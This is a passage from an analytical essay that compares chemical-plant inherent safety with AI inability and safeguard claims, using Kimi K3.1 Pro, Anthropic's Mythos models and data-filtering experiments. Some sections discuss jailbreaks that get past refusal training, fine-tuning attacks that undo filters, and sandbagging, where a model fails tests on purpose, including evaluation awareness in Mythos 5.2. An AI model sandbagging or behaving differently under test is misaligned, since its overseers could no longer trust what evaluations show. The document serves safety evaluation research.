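Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests. Lee and colleagues classify claims based on it as "intrinsic", along with claims that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. They say these claims rest on properties inside the model that make unsafe actions "inherently infeasible". If a filter or other software around the model produces the refusal, they call the claim control-based.

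Their dividing line is whether the measure is inside the model, which has some merit. A trained refusal needs no extra equipment, applies to every request and goes wherever the weights go, so it is harder to separate from the model than a classifier is.

But a control can be built into a hazardous material without removing the hazard. Styrene, the liquid used to make polystyrene, can react with itself and overheat in storage, so manufacturers dissolve a small amount of a chemical inhibitor in it. The inhibitor travels with the styrene, but it runs out over time, leaving the styrene as reactive as before. Because the tank still contains a reactive liquid, it is not inherently safe against overheating.

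Refusal training similarly leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, and people often get it out. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Not every attack sought something catastrophic, but with this many successes it is hard to call an action infeasible because a model is trained to refuse it.

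*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), a follow-up to Varshney's paper, made a similar distinction about a different technique. Some developers keep a complex model, produce an explanation of its behaviour afterwards and use the explanation to repair faults. The paper says this is not inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule the model uses to make predictions. Refusal training also repairs a model's behaviour after the fact and leaves the underlying ability in place.

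Feakins and colleagues treat training on human feedback as risk reduction. In their example, the developer cannot keep all weapons knowledge out of the training data, so it uses human feedback to steer the model away from harmful answers. Because that method is imperfect, the developer adds guardrails and further training for the remaining risk. They also point out that training on human approval can make a model more inclined to flatter its users. The developer has to decide whether to accept that new risk, much as a plant's owner might when a replacement chemical brings its own problems.

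Feakins and colleagues have the stronger argument. An inability claim has to hold after someone has removed the model's restrictions, and a trained refusal is one of those restrictions. A refusal can support a safeguard claim, or a propensity claim about what the model tends to do. The label matters because a developer could say that its model "cannot" help with pathogens whether the model is unable to help or only refuses, and a reader might give the statement more credit than a refusal deserves.

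### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without the company's classifiers or account checks, so the company has to rely on what it did to the training data and the model.

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish its weights by 4 November. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. Constantin also noted that nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

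*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot's model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as its later training increased, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general mid-training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Mid-training follows the initial training on huge amounts of text, and in reinforcement learning a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Moonshot removed the security material and the security tasks but kept the general coding tasks.

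It then compared the released model with a version trained on the security material. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defences switched on. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the target run code of the attacker's choice. The version trained on the security material succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released model on 81.0%. The predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33.3%.

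The removal lowered the model's success rate by 9.5 percentage points, or about a tenth of its successes. It also doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, which makes the effect sound larger. A more useful figure is the average number of flaws an attacker would have to try to find one that worked. If the tasks are typical and the results independent, that number is about 1.1 with the unfiltered version, 1.2 with the released model and 3 with K3. Without the removal, the upgrade from K3 would have raised the success rate by 57.2 points, and the removal cancelled a sixth of that gain.

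K3.1 Pro's 81% success rate rules out elimination. Whether the change was a reduction depends on the comparison, just as a chemical plant's technology can be inherently safer only than some other technology. K3.1 Pro is less dangerous than the version Moonshot kept to itself, but much more dangerous than the model it had already published. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reported the company's statement that it had reduced the cyber-offensive capabilities of its newest model. This is true only in comparison with the unreleased version. Similarly, a plant with a 33-tonne tank that planned a 90-tonne one and built an 81-tonne one would have reduced its planned stock but increased its actual stock.

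The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) counts reducing a hazard as inherent risk management if the hazard becomes small enough for its consequences to be tolerable. By this definition, Moonshot would need to show that a model with an 81% success rate is tolerable on its own, given that users could remove any safeguards.

According to Maier, Moonshot says that open models should not set new records in hacking ability, and that proprietary models released three or more months earlier are still ahead of K3.1 Pro. Moonshot also reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored higher, at 85.7%. If attackers can already download a model that is better at hacking, K3.1 Pro may add little risk.

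That is a reasonable argument about added risk, but the comparison with proprietary models is incomplete. Their developers can protect them with classifiers, account checks and monitoring, which Moonshot cannot do for a model on someone else's computer. A closed model that scores 90% behind good safeguards might help fewer attackers than an open model that scores 81%.

Government tests suggest that Moonshot's safeguards contributed little in K3, the previous version. NIST, the American standards institute, reported that in tests by US and British government evaluators, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. K3's limited skill therefore protected the network better than its safeguards did.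 The jump from 33.3% to 81% on Moonshot's exploit test suggests that much of that protection is gone in K3.1 Pro.

So Moonshot's measure was a modest reduction compared with what the company might have released, and too small to count as inherent safety. One likely reason is that it came late. K3.1 Pro uses the same base as K3, so removing data from the later stages did not remove what the model had learned earlier. Another likely reason is that writing an exploit depends largely on understanding code, and Moonshot wanted the model to excel at that. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

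### When the hazard is also the product

The older fields also have hazards that cannot be removed without losing the product. Chlorine disinfects water because it is toxic to microbes. A nuclear reactor cannot make power without producing fission products, and Britain's nuclear regulator asks for inherently safe design only as far as the facility's purpose allows.

Explosives are perhaps the closest match to AI, because people misuse them on purpose. Nitroglycerine can go off if somebody drops it. In 1867 Alfred Nobel patented dynamite, which is nitroglycerine soaked into an absorbent earth. It survives rough handling and needs a detonator. Dynamite is inherently safer than nitroglycerine against accidents but not against bombers, and it may be worse in their hands because it is easier to carry. Governments deal with bombers mainly through licences, locked stores and record-keeping, which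 are lower-level controls.

The ability to exploit software flaws is similar. Companies hire people to break into their systems, then fix the flaws those people find, and a working exploit is the most convincing evidence that a flaw is serious. Moonshot argues that open access to such skills helps defenders, including teams that maintain old code which rarely gets a security review. It thinks the capability should spread gradually.

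Defenders can also remove hazards for good, because once they repair a flaw, nobody can exploit it on an updated machine, whichever model they use. Taking the skill out of a model might therefore eliminate one hazard, the model's usefulness to attackers, but leave another, the flaws themselves.

The balance between attackers and defenders depends partly on who runs the model first. Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws and a model can find 80% of them. If the defenders run it first and repair what it finds, four flaws remain. An attacker who then runs the same model finds about three of those if its misses are random, or none if it always misses the same ones. If the attacker runs it first, 16 flaws are open to attack. Real defenders do worse than this because many organisations take months to install repairs, so a short head start helps them little.

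A developer could give defenders a head start by offering the full skill only to verified security teams. This depends on account checks, which are near the bottom of the hierarchy, but it may prevent more harm than removing the skill, which ranks higher.

Hansson asks whether a bridge designer is also responsible for preventing misuse, such as people throwing objects from the bridge or committing crimes in its dark corners. Engineers have not traditionally thought so. Hansson's argument for a wider duty is that designers can often solve problems that are nearly impossible for later users to solve. The argument against it is that nobody can foresee every misuse. Both arguments apply to AI developers, but the second is weak for hacking and biological weapons, which companies' policies already name as foreseeable misuses.

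The case for removing a dangerous capability is stronger in biology, where fewer customers would miss the most dangerous skills, although methods for modifying viruses also serve vaccine research. Companies have still mostly kept the capability and added safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A safety engineer would want to know whether those companies first considered removing the skill and, if so, why they rejected that option.

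### Capability limits as smaller stocks

A general limit on model capability looks like the counterpart of a smaller chemical tank. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on such limits. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want companies to have safeguards in place before each step up. A week earlier, Stanciuc (2026) had reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, proposed perplexity as the shared measure.

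Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is one divided by their geometric mean:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model gives four successive words the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. These multiply to 1/256, whose fourth root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

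Limiting a model's capabilities is attractive for the same reason as storing a hazardous chemical in a small tank. If a model is too weak to design a new pathogen, its developer doesn't need to estimate how often a filter would fail to block such a design.

An agreement between companies, though, is more like a rule against filling a large tank to the top, because it works only while the companies keep to it. A data centre too small to train the stronger model would be the equivalent of a smaller tank. The proposal also lets companies raise the limit once they have adequate safeguards, so with each increase they would rely on safeguards for a capability that was previously absent.

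Perplexity is also a less direct measure of danger than tonnes. A plant's worst possible leak depends closely on how much it stores, but Kimi K3 scored 33.3% on an exploit test and K3.1 Pro, built on the same base model, scored 81%. The two differ mainly in later training, much of it reinforcement learning, which rewards completing tasks instead of predicting text. A limit on perplexity might barely have detected the change.

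Companies held to such a limit would also have a reason to put more of their effort into reinforcement learning. They would then resemble the chlorine plant that shrinks its tank and needs five times as many lorry deliveries. In both cases, the measured quantity improves while the hazard moves somewhere that isn't measured.

Even with a better measure, capabilities would differ from chemicals in one way. Halving a chemical stock roughly halves the largest possible release, and the tank can empty only once. A model's skill does not run out with use, and people can run thousands of copies at once. If an attacker aimed K3.1 Pro at 1,000 flaws like those in Moonshot's test, it would exploit about 810, compared with 905 for the unfiltered version, and the attacker could repeat this against new flaws the following week. Unlike a smaller tank, a partial cut in capability therefore does not limit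 the total harm. The complete absence of a capability does, unless copies that cannot do the task alone can do it together.

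## Showing that a capability is absent

If people are to be protected by a model's lack of a capability, someone has to confirm that the capability is absent before the model goes into use. Premise 3 is that a developer can show this as firmly as an engineer can show that a solvent is absent from a plant. The engineer's job is easier, because a plant has a storeroom and purchasing records to check, whereas a developer has to find out what a model can do by giving it tasks.

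A model that writes a working exploit has shown that it can write exploits, but a failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the skill, or the testers may have chosen the wrong task, prompted the model badly or stopped too early. The aim of an inability argument is to rule out every explanation except a missing skill.

Chemists have a milder version of this problem. When a laboratory tests drinking water for a trace contaminant and reports "not detected", the water may still contain an amount too small for the instrument to pick up. But the chemist knows the instrument's detection limit, because the laboratory has run it on samples containing known amounts of the contaminant. Developers seldom know the detection limit of a capability test.

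### From a feared harm to a test

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote out an inability argument for cyberattacks step by step, to make explicit what developers were already arguing implicitly.

The argument starts from harm scenarios, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a "technical non-expert", who ranks above a complete novice, uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The model counts as dangerous in this scenario if it lets that person work as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice, the next tier up.

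Nobody can test every scenario, so Goemans and colleagues concentrate on the easiest ones, which need the least sophisticated abilities. They reason that if a model cannot help with those, it is unlikely to be a serious worry elsewhere. This reasoning works less well for models than for people, because models can be good at things that take a human years to learn and bad at things a beginner finds obvious. The scenarios therefore have to be the easiest ones for the model, and testers don't know in advance which those are.

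They may also miss a scenario entirely. Goemans and colleagues note that governments keep some methods of attack secret, and suggest that developers work with national cybersecurity authorities. Attacks that nobody has invented yet are a bigger gap because they can't be tested. For these, the template relies on monitoring after release, a promise to revise the safety case if something new turns up, and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline.

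Monitoring and withdrawal are sensible, but they are safeguards. Even a carefully built inability argument therefore contains a safeguard claim, which covers the attacks nobody foresaw. Goemans and colleagues note that this claim could fail because harm might arrive faster than the monitors can respond, or because a company has strong incentives not to withdraw its own product. A company that has published the weights cannot withdraw the model.

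The next step is to make each scenario testable. Testers cannot safely try a model on a real power station, so they use proxy tasks that should track the real ability. In the cyber template these are capture-the-flag challenges, where the solver has to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. A computer can mark them by checking the string. To set the pass mark, testers need to know how non-experts and apprentices score with only an internet search to help them.

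A proxy can mislead in either direction. If it is harder than the real attack, or just different, the model may fail the proxy and still be useful to an attacker. Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks the model does badly on, and that separate scores for each skill may not show what the model can do by combining them. A proxy can also be easier than the real attack, so a model may pass it but be little help to an attacker. This second error is less serious for a safety case, because it may lead to unnecessary precautions but not to a false claim that the capability is absent.

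### Getting the most out of the model

A determined user may get far more out of a model than a tester who types in a question and records the answer. Testers therefore try many prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, add software that lets it work through a problem in stages (known as scaffolding), and fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the task done well. Goemans and colleagues say the effort needed depends on the scenario. Modest effort may be enough if the attacker is an amateur, but if the attacker is a state, testers should continue until no known technique seems likely to improve the model's performance much.

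Even then, some gap will remain. Companies that discover better techniques have reasons to keep them secret, and an intelligence agency may have a private collection of software flaws that would make better training examples than any evaluator has. Clymer and colleagues concede that a red team (a group that plays the attacker) will probably not find the best scaffolding for a given task, and ask developers to show instead that the red team is "sufficiently competitive" with real attackers. This requires a judgement about people as much as about the model.

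The budget a model gets in a test can also affect its score. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). One biology test compared the previous version, 5.1, with 57 people on a problem of modelling and designing RNA sequences. According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, the people could spend two to three hours on it, while the model got two hours of tool use and a million tokens (short pieces of text), which cost about $50. The reviewers put the pay of scientists in this field at $150 to $250 an hour and estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. A bigger budget might have given a better score, and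 the reviewers asked Anthropic to show how the score changes as the budget grows.

A model can also fail a dangerous task by refusing it, which does not show that it lacks the skill. Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 describes the usual remedy, which is to test a "helpful-only" version with its harmlessness training removed. Even this version occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though Anthropic did not think this significantly affected its conclusions.

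### When the model notices the test

A model might also fail on purpose, which is called sandbagging. It could have a motive to do this if a high score would lead its developer to restrict it or shut it down. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging.

Models have since become much better at noticing tests. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in nearly every case that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up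 from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for saying almost nothing about how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

These tests looked at how the model behaves rather than what it can do, so they bear most directly on propensity claims. A model that recognises a test of its biology skills may still do its best. To sandbag, it would also need a reason to look weak, and it would have to fail in a way that looked natural. But it can't underperform only on tests unless it can tell them from ordinary use, and we can no longer rely on models being unable to do this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

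The main defence against a model hiding a skill is to fine-tune it on correct solutions, after which it should start to show the skill. Clymer and colleagues call failure after this kind of training strong evidence of inability, at least for strategies that the training examples contain. Goemans and colleagues mostly agree, but point out that the examples show how a human expert does the task. A model might be unable to use that method but able to use another that the testers never thought of.

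Testers can check their methods by deliberately training a model to hide a skill, then seeing whether colleagues who don't know about it can recover it. This is the nearest equivalent to the chemist's prepared sample. The test gives a detection limit for skills hidden in that way, which may differ from how skills are hidden in other models.

### From failure to absence

Even if the scenarios are complete, the proxies are good, the testers have tried everything and the model fails every task, the strength of the conclusion depends partly on how many tasks there were. If a model fails 60 out of 60 independent tasks, its true success rate on tasks of that sort could still be as high as about 5%, by the usual 95% standard. (The upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of tasks.) At that rate, an attacker who tried 100 targets would succeed against about five on average. To bring the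 limit down to 1 in 10,000, the model would have to fail all of 30,000 tasks, and an evaluator is unlikely to have nearly that many realistic cyber challenges.

Developers therefore rely more on a safety margin, the distance between what the model can do and what the harm would require, than on counting failures. If a model fails at tasks much easier than the dangerous ones, the testers don't need perfect prompts, because a better prompt would have to improve the model enormously to change the conclusion. Goemans and colleagues recommend a conservatively low pass mark to allow for tricks that the evaluators missed.

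An inability claim can be nearly certain when a model falls far enough short of the capability in question. GPT-2, released in 2019, can read only about 750 words at a time and tends to become incoherent within a few paragraphs. OpenAI published the weights, so anyone has had years to try to improve it with any tools they liked. The claim that GPT-2 cannot guide a novice through making a biological weapon is at least as secure as most chemical inventories. Incomplete elicitation is hardly a concern, and neither is sandbagging, since a program that cannot sustain a short argument is not capable enough to underperform deliberately.

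Premise 3 is true of some models, such as GPT-2, but those models cause little concern. Developers most need the claim for their newest models, where the margin is smaller and harder to measure. The next two findings are about these newer models.

### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment on whether AI helps beginners in a real biology laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked in four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, without a teacher or written protocols. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety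 classifiers were switched off, so the trial measured what the models could contribute without those safeguards.

The tasks modelled the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was one that researchers use to carry genes into cells. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from. The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

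Only nine people completed all three, four of the 77 with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to show that AI didn't help. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Other results leaned towards some benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

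Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% would finish without AI and 40.4% with it, but the work proved much harder than they had assumed. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial like this one would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. The trial is decent evidence against a huge effect but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

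The trial measured what beginners get out of a model, whereas an inability claim is about what the model can do in the hands of whoever is best at using it. Participants had four hours of training in using AI. Two fifths of those who had AI never uploaded a picture to the model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their results as an estimate of the worst case. However, they supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find, so in that respect the trial was easier than a real attack.

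By 2025 leading models were beating experts on written biology tests, yet in one trial they made little difference to whether beginners could finish the practical work. For these users, the written tests overstated the danger. That ought to make failure on a written test more reassuring, but the best models no longer fail those tests, so a developer who wants to claim inability has to run slow and expensive trials with people. The models in this trial were at least six months old when the results came out.

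### Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5.2

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns replacing the rare specialists who could design new weapons. The company treats its recent models as having reached the lower threshold, which concerns help with known weapons, although it says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has reached it.

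Some of the evidence comes from an exercise in which teams used the model for up to 16 hours on research scenarios, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another on rare earths. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. No report scored higher than 3 out of 10 on feasibility. The model kept making subtle errors of judgement, such as citing research that was only superficially relevant and overrating the novelty of its ideas. However, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Most participants said they could not have finished in time without it (13 of 16 on bacteriophages and 14 of 16 on rare earths).

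These results are mixed. A model that saves three weeks of work is far more capable than GPT-2, and Anthropic's conclusion depends on what the model still lacks, mainly judgement and originality. The teams also had significant operational problems, which the company attributed partly to its products and tools. An attacker with better tools might get a better plan out of the same model.

Mowshowitz, who writes long commentaries on each new model, agrees with the verdict but asks what score would have crossed the threshold. An inspector can report 18 tonnes against a limit of 20, but a feasibility score of 3 has no published limit, so an outsider cannot tell how much margin is left. Mowshowitz also doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it mattered, though the chance that this upgrade had crossed the line seemed small.

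Such a judgement can depend on only a few people. Three experts rated the previous version, Mythos 5.1, from 0 to 4 on its help with chemical weapons. Two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. With only three raters and so much disagreement, replacing one could change the result. The LessWrong reviewers also concluded that the model was unlikely to have crossed the threshold, but they estimated that the judgement may rest on fewer than ten experts and objected that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks.

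Anthropic also ran a proxy test in which people planned a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease, so that nobody had to design a weapon. Five biologists, some specialists and some generalists, each worked with an expert in using AI. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists were still slightly better at spotting technical problems that the model missed. If specialists had no advantage at all in a similar exercise, that would seriously undermine the inability claim.

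Anthropic does not seem to regard its "not crossed" finding as conclusive. It still restricted access to some of Mythos 5.1's biology research abilities, citing the model's advanced skills. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* describes the same pattern with Mythos 5. It proposes that developers keep the two thresholds but add warning levels between them, since they are already making decisions in that range. Anthropic's policy would have let it treat "not crossed" as final, but adding the safeguards was the better choice because the margin was so thin.

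### How developers test safeguards

A developer who admits that a model has the capability has to show that the safeguards hold, and the most common evidence is the time that red teams spend trying to break them. They usually look for a universal jailbreak, a way around a model's safety rules that works on many requests. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time the institute's red teams needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement. Every system they tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass.

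In June 2026, Anthropic reported a better result for Fable 5, saying that internal and external red teams had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours (*Anthropic brings Mythos to the masses with Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

A thousand hours of red teaming without a universal jailbreak has the same limits as 60 failed tasks. If testers find jailbreaks at a steady rate, the true rate could still be about three per 1,000 hours. At that rate, a hundred attackers as skilled as the testers, each working ten hours a week, would find about three universal jailbreaks a week. The steady rate is a crude assumption, and few attackers are as good as professionals, but the public can put in far more hours than any red team.

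Bug bounties, like the one Anthropic runs for its biology safeguards, get some of those hours from outsiders. A bounty attracts people with unusual ideas whom the company would never have hired, and it continues after release. But a lack of reports could mean that nobody can break the safeguards, that few people tried, or that somebody succeeded and had a reason not to report it.

The third measure is the attack success rate, the share of a fixed set of attack prompts that get a dangerous answer. If 10 out of 10,000 do, the rate is 0.1%. This is useful for comparing two versions of a filter, but it covers only attacks the testers already had. A new attack may succeed every time, and the measured rate won't change until testers add it to the set.

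Safeguard claims can also depend on inability claims. Fable 5 hands certain risky requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, which lacks the reasoning ability to complete them, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The handover protects people only if Opus 4.8 does lack that ability, so someone has to establish what it can do as well as test the routing.

### Which is easier to measure

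There is a good case that a safeguard's failure rate is easier to measure than a capability's absence. Safeguard testers can observe failures directly. They send an attack and see within minutes whether the model gives a dangerous answer, and they can easily repeat this thousands of times. After release, the company can keep learning from real attempts. Capability testers have to rely on proxies, because nobody will build a pathogen to find out whether a model can help. A realistic proxy test can take eight weeks and produce nine successes, and if the testers' conclusion is wrong, they may find out only from a real-world attack.

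The opposing argument is that capability testers are stronger than most of the attackers they stand in for, as long as the developer keeps the weights to itself. The testers can remove the refusals, fine-tune the model and give it any tool, none of which an ordinary customer can do to the same extent. A red team testing safeguards usually works through the same interface as the public, with far less time than the public has. A failed attempt by a capable tester with full access is therefore more informative than one by a red team. If the weights are public, the testers lose this advantage, since an attacker can do everything they did, perhaps with more money.

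Safeguards can also fail all at once. If someone posts a universal jailbreak, the failure rate can rise from near zero to near 100% within a day for anyone who has read the post. A jailbreak cannot elicit a capability the model lacks, though further training after release may add that capability.

Both arguments seem right, but for different models. A safeguard's failure rate is easy to measure, but it depends on the particular attackers tested as much as on the safeguard, so a precise measurement can still be a poor forecast. The absence of a capability is hard to measure, but a crude measurement is good enough when a model is far below the dangerous level, as GPT-2 is. For a model like Mythos 5.2, evaluators have to use a few dozen participants and graders to distinguish a score of 3 out of 10 from whatever score would be too high, so for now the safeguards are probably easier to check.

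## Whether an absent capability stays absent

An inability finding describes a model on the day it was tested, but people may use the model for years afterwards. Premise 4 is that the capability stays absent. This isn't guaranteed in the older fields either, because an eliminated hazard can come back.

### Keeping a hazard out of a plant

Suppose a factory stops buying a toxic solvent and cleans its parts with soapy water instead. Two years later it starts making a product that water would rust, so somebody orders the old solvent again and the hazard returns.

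Plants try to prevent this with management of change, a formal review before each modification. At Flixborough, workers fitted the bypass pipe without a proper engineering design, which such a review should catch. OSHA requires employers that handle highly hazardous chemicals to have written procedures for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. Before a change, the review must cover the technical reason for it, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long it will last and who must authorise it. Employers must also train the affected workers before start-up and update the plant's safety records. The rule exempts "replacements in kind", such as a new valve with the same specification as the worn one.

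The Virginia Department of Labor and Industry's *Program Directive 12249* (2023) notes that the federal standard emphasises management controls instead of specific engineering rules. So maintaining elimination, the top level of the hierarchy, over the years depends on reviews and signatures, which are administrative controls. Elimination is still more durable than most guards, because somebody has to act to bring the solvent back, whereas a guard can fail through wear or neglect.

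The nearest AI counterpart is retesting. Google, for example, lets an inability finding stand until a later version is materially more capable. Deciding what counts as "materially" is like deciding whether a new valve is a replacement in kind, except that a model has no specification to compare. Kimi K3.1 Pro used the same base as K3 but was far better at writing exploits.

A plant's owner also controls nearly all the changes that matter, and an invention elsewhere does not bring back a solvent the owner has removed. But a model's abilities depend partly on what other people build around it. Ziosi and colleagues point out that these abilities vary with context, prompting, connected tools and downstream systems, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. A full equivalent of management of change would have to cover modifications by customers and others whom the developer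 may never meet.

### How a capability can arrive after the test

Further training is the most direct way to add a missing capability. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can teach it things its developer left out. A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service can inspect the training examples, but not what people do with a copy of the model on their own computers.

Tools can supply a missing skill without changing the model. A model that is bad at arithmetic becomes good at it when connected to a calculator. Databases, laboratory software and specialised scientific models can supply other skills in the same way, and some of these tools may not exist when the testers do their work.

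Better prompts and agent software can raise a model's success rate by catching its mistakes. A model that gets each step of a ten-step task right 80% of the time completes the whole task about 11% of the time. If new software detects each failed step and lets the model retry it once, the success rate rises to 96% per step and about 66% for the task, with the same weights. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer.

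Documents are the easiest thing to give a model that lacks a capability. A user can paste a manual into the prompt or connect the model to a search engine that finds one.

Several models working together can also succeed where each would fail alone. One might plan well but lack specialist knowledge, and another might have the knowledge but lose track of a long project. Testers who examine one model at a time will not see what a combination can do, and the models may come from different companies.

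Good testers try many of these additions before release, so the main threat to the claim is whatever appears later. A wide safety margin helps here too. Years of new prompts and tools have not made GPT-2 dangerous, because it lacks the general ability to use them. A clever model that has never read about a particular subject is less protected, since one document might supply most of what it lacks. Developers who filter training data are trying to produce this kind of model.

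### Models that never read the dangerous text

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment on this question in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch, varying only what they filtered out of the training text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

An AI model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats, and the filter flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. The strict version discarded everything it flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. A looser version sent flagged documents from the final stage to a classifier, which kept the ones that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

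O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on harmless biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. On the original multiple-choice test, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, while guessing would score 25%. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a format in which the model did not see the options together. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

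Next they attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the threat-related documents, for up to 10,000 training steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with the best safeguards added after training. Attackers can usually undo those safeguards within a few hundred steps. The filtered models also still lacked the threat-related knowledge after further training on ordinary encyclopedia text. The same training rapidly removed the protection from models that relied on circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of harmful subjects.

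The filter protected much less well when the dangerous information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models answered the questions well. Models with circuit breaking resisted even when given the abstract, but no model, whatever its defences, resisted an attacker who combined fine-tuning with the abstracts.

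Filtering had removed facts from the model but left its ability to read and use them. O'Brien and colleagues reply that an attacker who can find the right document can read it without a model's help. That is a fair point about a single fact, but a novice may need someone to explain a document and apply it to a problem. Their test cannot measure how much such help a filtered model gives, because they designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract.

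### What it costs to put the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many. Anyone with the equipment and skill to run 100 steps can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) report in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such attack takes about ten hours on a single high-end chip and costs roughly $50.

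The larger cost is the data. O'Brien and colleagues used test questions and documents from a project that cost more than $200,000, and they think a good dataset for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and take considerable expert effort. If somebody posts such a dataset, other attackers pay only for the computing needed to undo the filter, much as anyone can use a jailbreak once it is public.

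Maiwald and colleagues tested a case in which the missing data is easy to get. They trained models on databases of protein sequences. Scientists use such models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein, but somebody could misuse them to help design a dangerous virus. When the researchers removed viral proteins from the training data, the larger models became clearly worse at tasks involving viruses, while their performance on other proteins hardly changed.

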